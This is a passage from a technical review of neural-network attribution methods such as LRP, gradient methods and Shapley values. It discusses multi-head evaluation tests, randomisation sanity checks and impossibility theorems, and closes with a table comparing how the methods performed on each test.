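Occlusion probably fails at subtraction because the networks were trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and respond unpredictably when one is missing. The equal split fails on both tasks, but this result is for LSTM gates and may not apply to attention layers, where AttnLRP uses an equal split with good results.

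Each of these networks has a single output. A network trained to output both the sum and the difference of two numbers would better test a method on several heads. The second number should have positive relevance for one head and negative relevance for the other, so a method that ignored the choice of head would get one of them wrong. The simulated DNA task of Shrikumar and colleagues comes close to this, with known motifs and three outputs on shared layers, but they used it to compare variants of DeepLIFT with gradient methods rather than with LRP's other rules.

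In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026), Higgs and colleagues used a Lorenz-63 network that forecasts the variables x, y and z with three single-neuron heads on the same hidden layers. They compared each output's maps with a reference calculated from the system's equations.

The references are calculated from derivatives. One of the equations is dx/dt = 10·(y − x), so raising y by 1 raises x by about 0.1 after one time step of 0.01. Combining such effects over the forecast's 25 steps gives the true sensitivity of every output to every input, which is the reference for the plain gradient. Multiplying this sensitivity by the current state gives a reference for Gradient × Input and LRP, and averaging the sensitivity along a path from a baseline gives one for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

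At 500 points, the maps mostly agreed with the references designed for them. They had the right sign in 90 to 100 percent of cases, and the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, except for LRP with the z⁺-rule in one layer, where it was lower. The correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33 when the reference was designed for another kind of method. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods answer different questions, so none is best overall. For regression, they caution that LRP rules favouring positive contributions can distort the balance between opposing effects. The only perturbation method they tested was the exact Shapley value, and they discuss occlusion only in their review of other studies.

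This test checks specificity better than most because each output has its own reference, so a method that gave all three outputs the same map would score badly. But the published scores pool the three outputs, so a method could do poorly on one without anyone noticing.

The references describe the physical system, not the network, so a map can score poorly because of what the network has learned, as with GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture. The maps disagreed most with their references where the forecasts were best. Errors hardly grow in the stable parts of the system, so a network can predict well there even if its derivatives are quite wrong.

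### Randomised weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned in the randomised layers. In their experiments, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did.

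Like switching heads, the check replaces the weights at the top of the network and keeps the trunk, so a method that is insensitive to one change will probably be insensitive to the other. Sixt and colleagues exposed the same problem with their random-logit test, which changes the target instead of the weights.

Binder and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that the check is a poor way to rank methods, partly because it rewards noise. A method that returned a new random map every time would score very well because its maps would never resemble each other.

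They also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers are randomised. The activations below those layers stay the same, and strongly active units are still likely to contribute the most. In the small network, h1 is 4 and h2 is 1. If both of head A's weights are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, h1 makes the larger contribution in absolute terms 84 percent of the time. A correct explanation of the randomised network would therefore often still emphasise h1, and the check would penalise it for resembling the original.

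The objection is convincing against rankings, but a map that stays the same when the head's weights change sign is still faulty. For a network with several heads, the check makes sense as a pass-or-fail test that randomises one head at a time. The randomised head's map should change, and the other heads' maps should stay exactly the same. LRP started at a single logit meets the second requirement automatically, but a map that starts from all the heads does not.

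### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

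Completeness can hide a model's behaviour, as it does for head B. The head outputs 2 whether x2 is 0 or 2, so with a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give x2 a score of zero, as they would for a head that did not depend on x2. But raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 lowers B to 1.9, so a user who took the score to mean "no effect" would be wrong.

The theorem proves that such methods can fail, but not that they usually do. The result also depends on what the user wants to infer. Bilodeau and colleagues consider tasks such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, detecting spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. They recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly may then work better than a complex attribution method. In the example above, one extra run at x2 = 2.1 answers the question for every head at once.

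The theorem covers some LRP rules but not others. It doesn't apply to the z⁺-rule, which is not linear in this sense: merging heads A and B gave (4, 4), while adding their separate maps gave (3, 5). This isn't evidence that the z⁺-rule works better. In ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 gives the same map as Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, so in these networks it fails wherever Integrated Gradients does.

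*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and one trained model relies on the first while an equally accurate one relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The result limits what one can conclude about features in general from a single network, but a map can still be faithful to that network.

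### Which methods have passed which tests

The table groups the tests by the kind of network, and a dash means there is no result to report. Only the tests in the last row use separate heads, and those heads don't share activations. None of the tests compares LRP, gradient and perturbation methods on a trained network whose heads share a trunk but perform different tasks.

| Test | Network | LRP | Gradient methods | Perturbation methods |
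|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word removal, misclassified sentences | Classifier | 49 | 31 (Gradient × Input) | 50 (logit), 100 (probability) |
| Joined newsgroup posts | Classifier | 0.79–0.89 | 0.59–0.89 (Gradient × Input) | 0.83–0.89 (LIMSSE) |
| Subject of a verb | Classifier | 0.86–0.91 | 0.56–0.81 (Gradient × Input) | 0.62–0.67 (LIMSSE) |
| Masking for the second-ranked class | Classifier | SGLRP best | Guided Grad-CAM below CLRP | – |
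| Image grid, maps at the pixels | Classifier | High with the z⁺-rule or a large enough γ | Near chance | RISE poor |
| Boxes in Pascal VOC | Multi-label | 2.72 (composite), 1.49 (z⁺-rule) | 1.94 (Guided Backpropagation) | – |
| Simulated DNA motifs | Three labels, shared trunk | – | DeepLIFT with RevealCancel correct, others sometimes wrong | – |
| Subtraction | One regression output | Correct if the signal gets all the relevance | Correct (Gradient × Input) | Occlusion unreliable |
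| Lorenz-63 | Three regression outputs, shared trunk | Close to its reference, except with the z⁺-rule | Close to their references | Shapley values close to their reference |
| Disconnected image grid | Separate heads, no shared activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect, but Grad-CAM fails | Occlusion good, RISE inconsistent |
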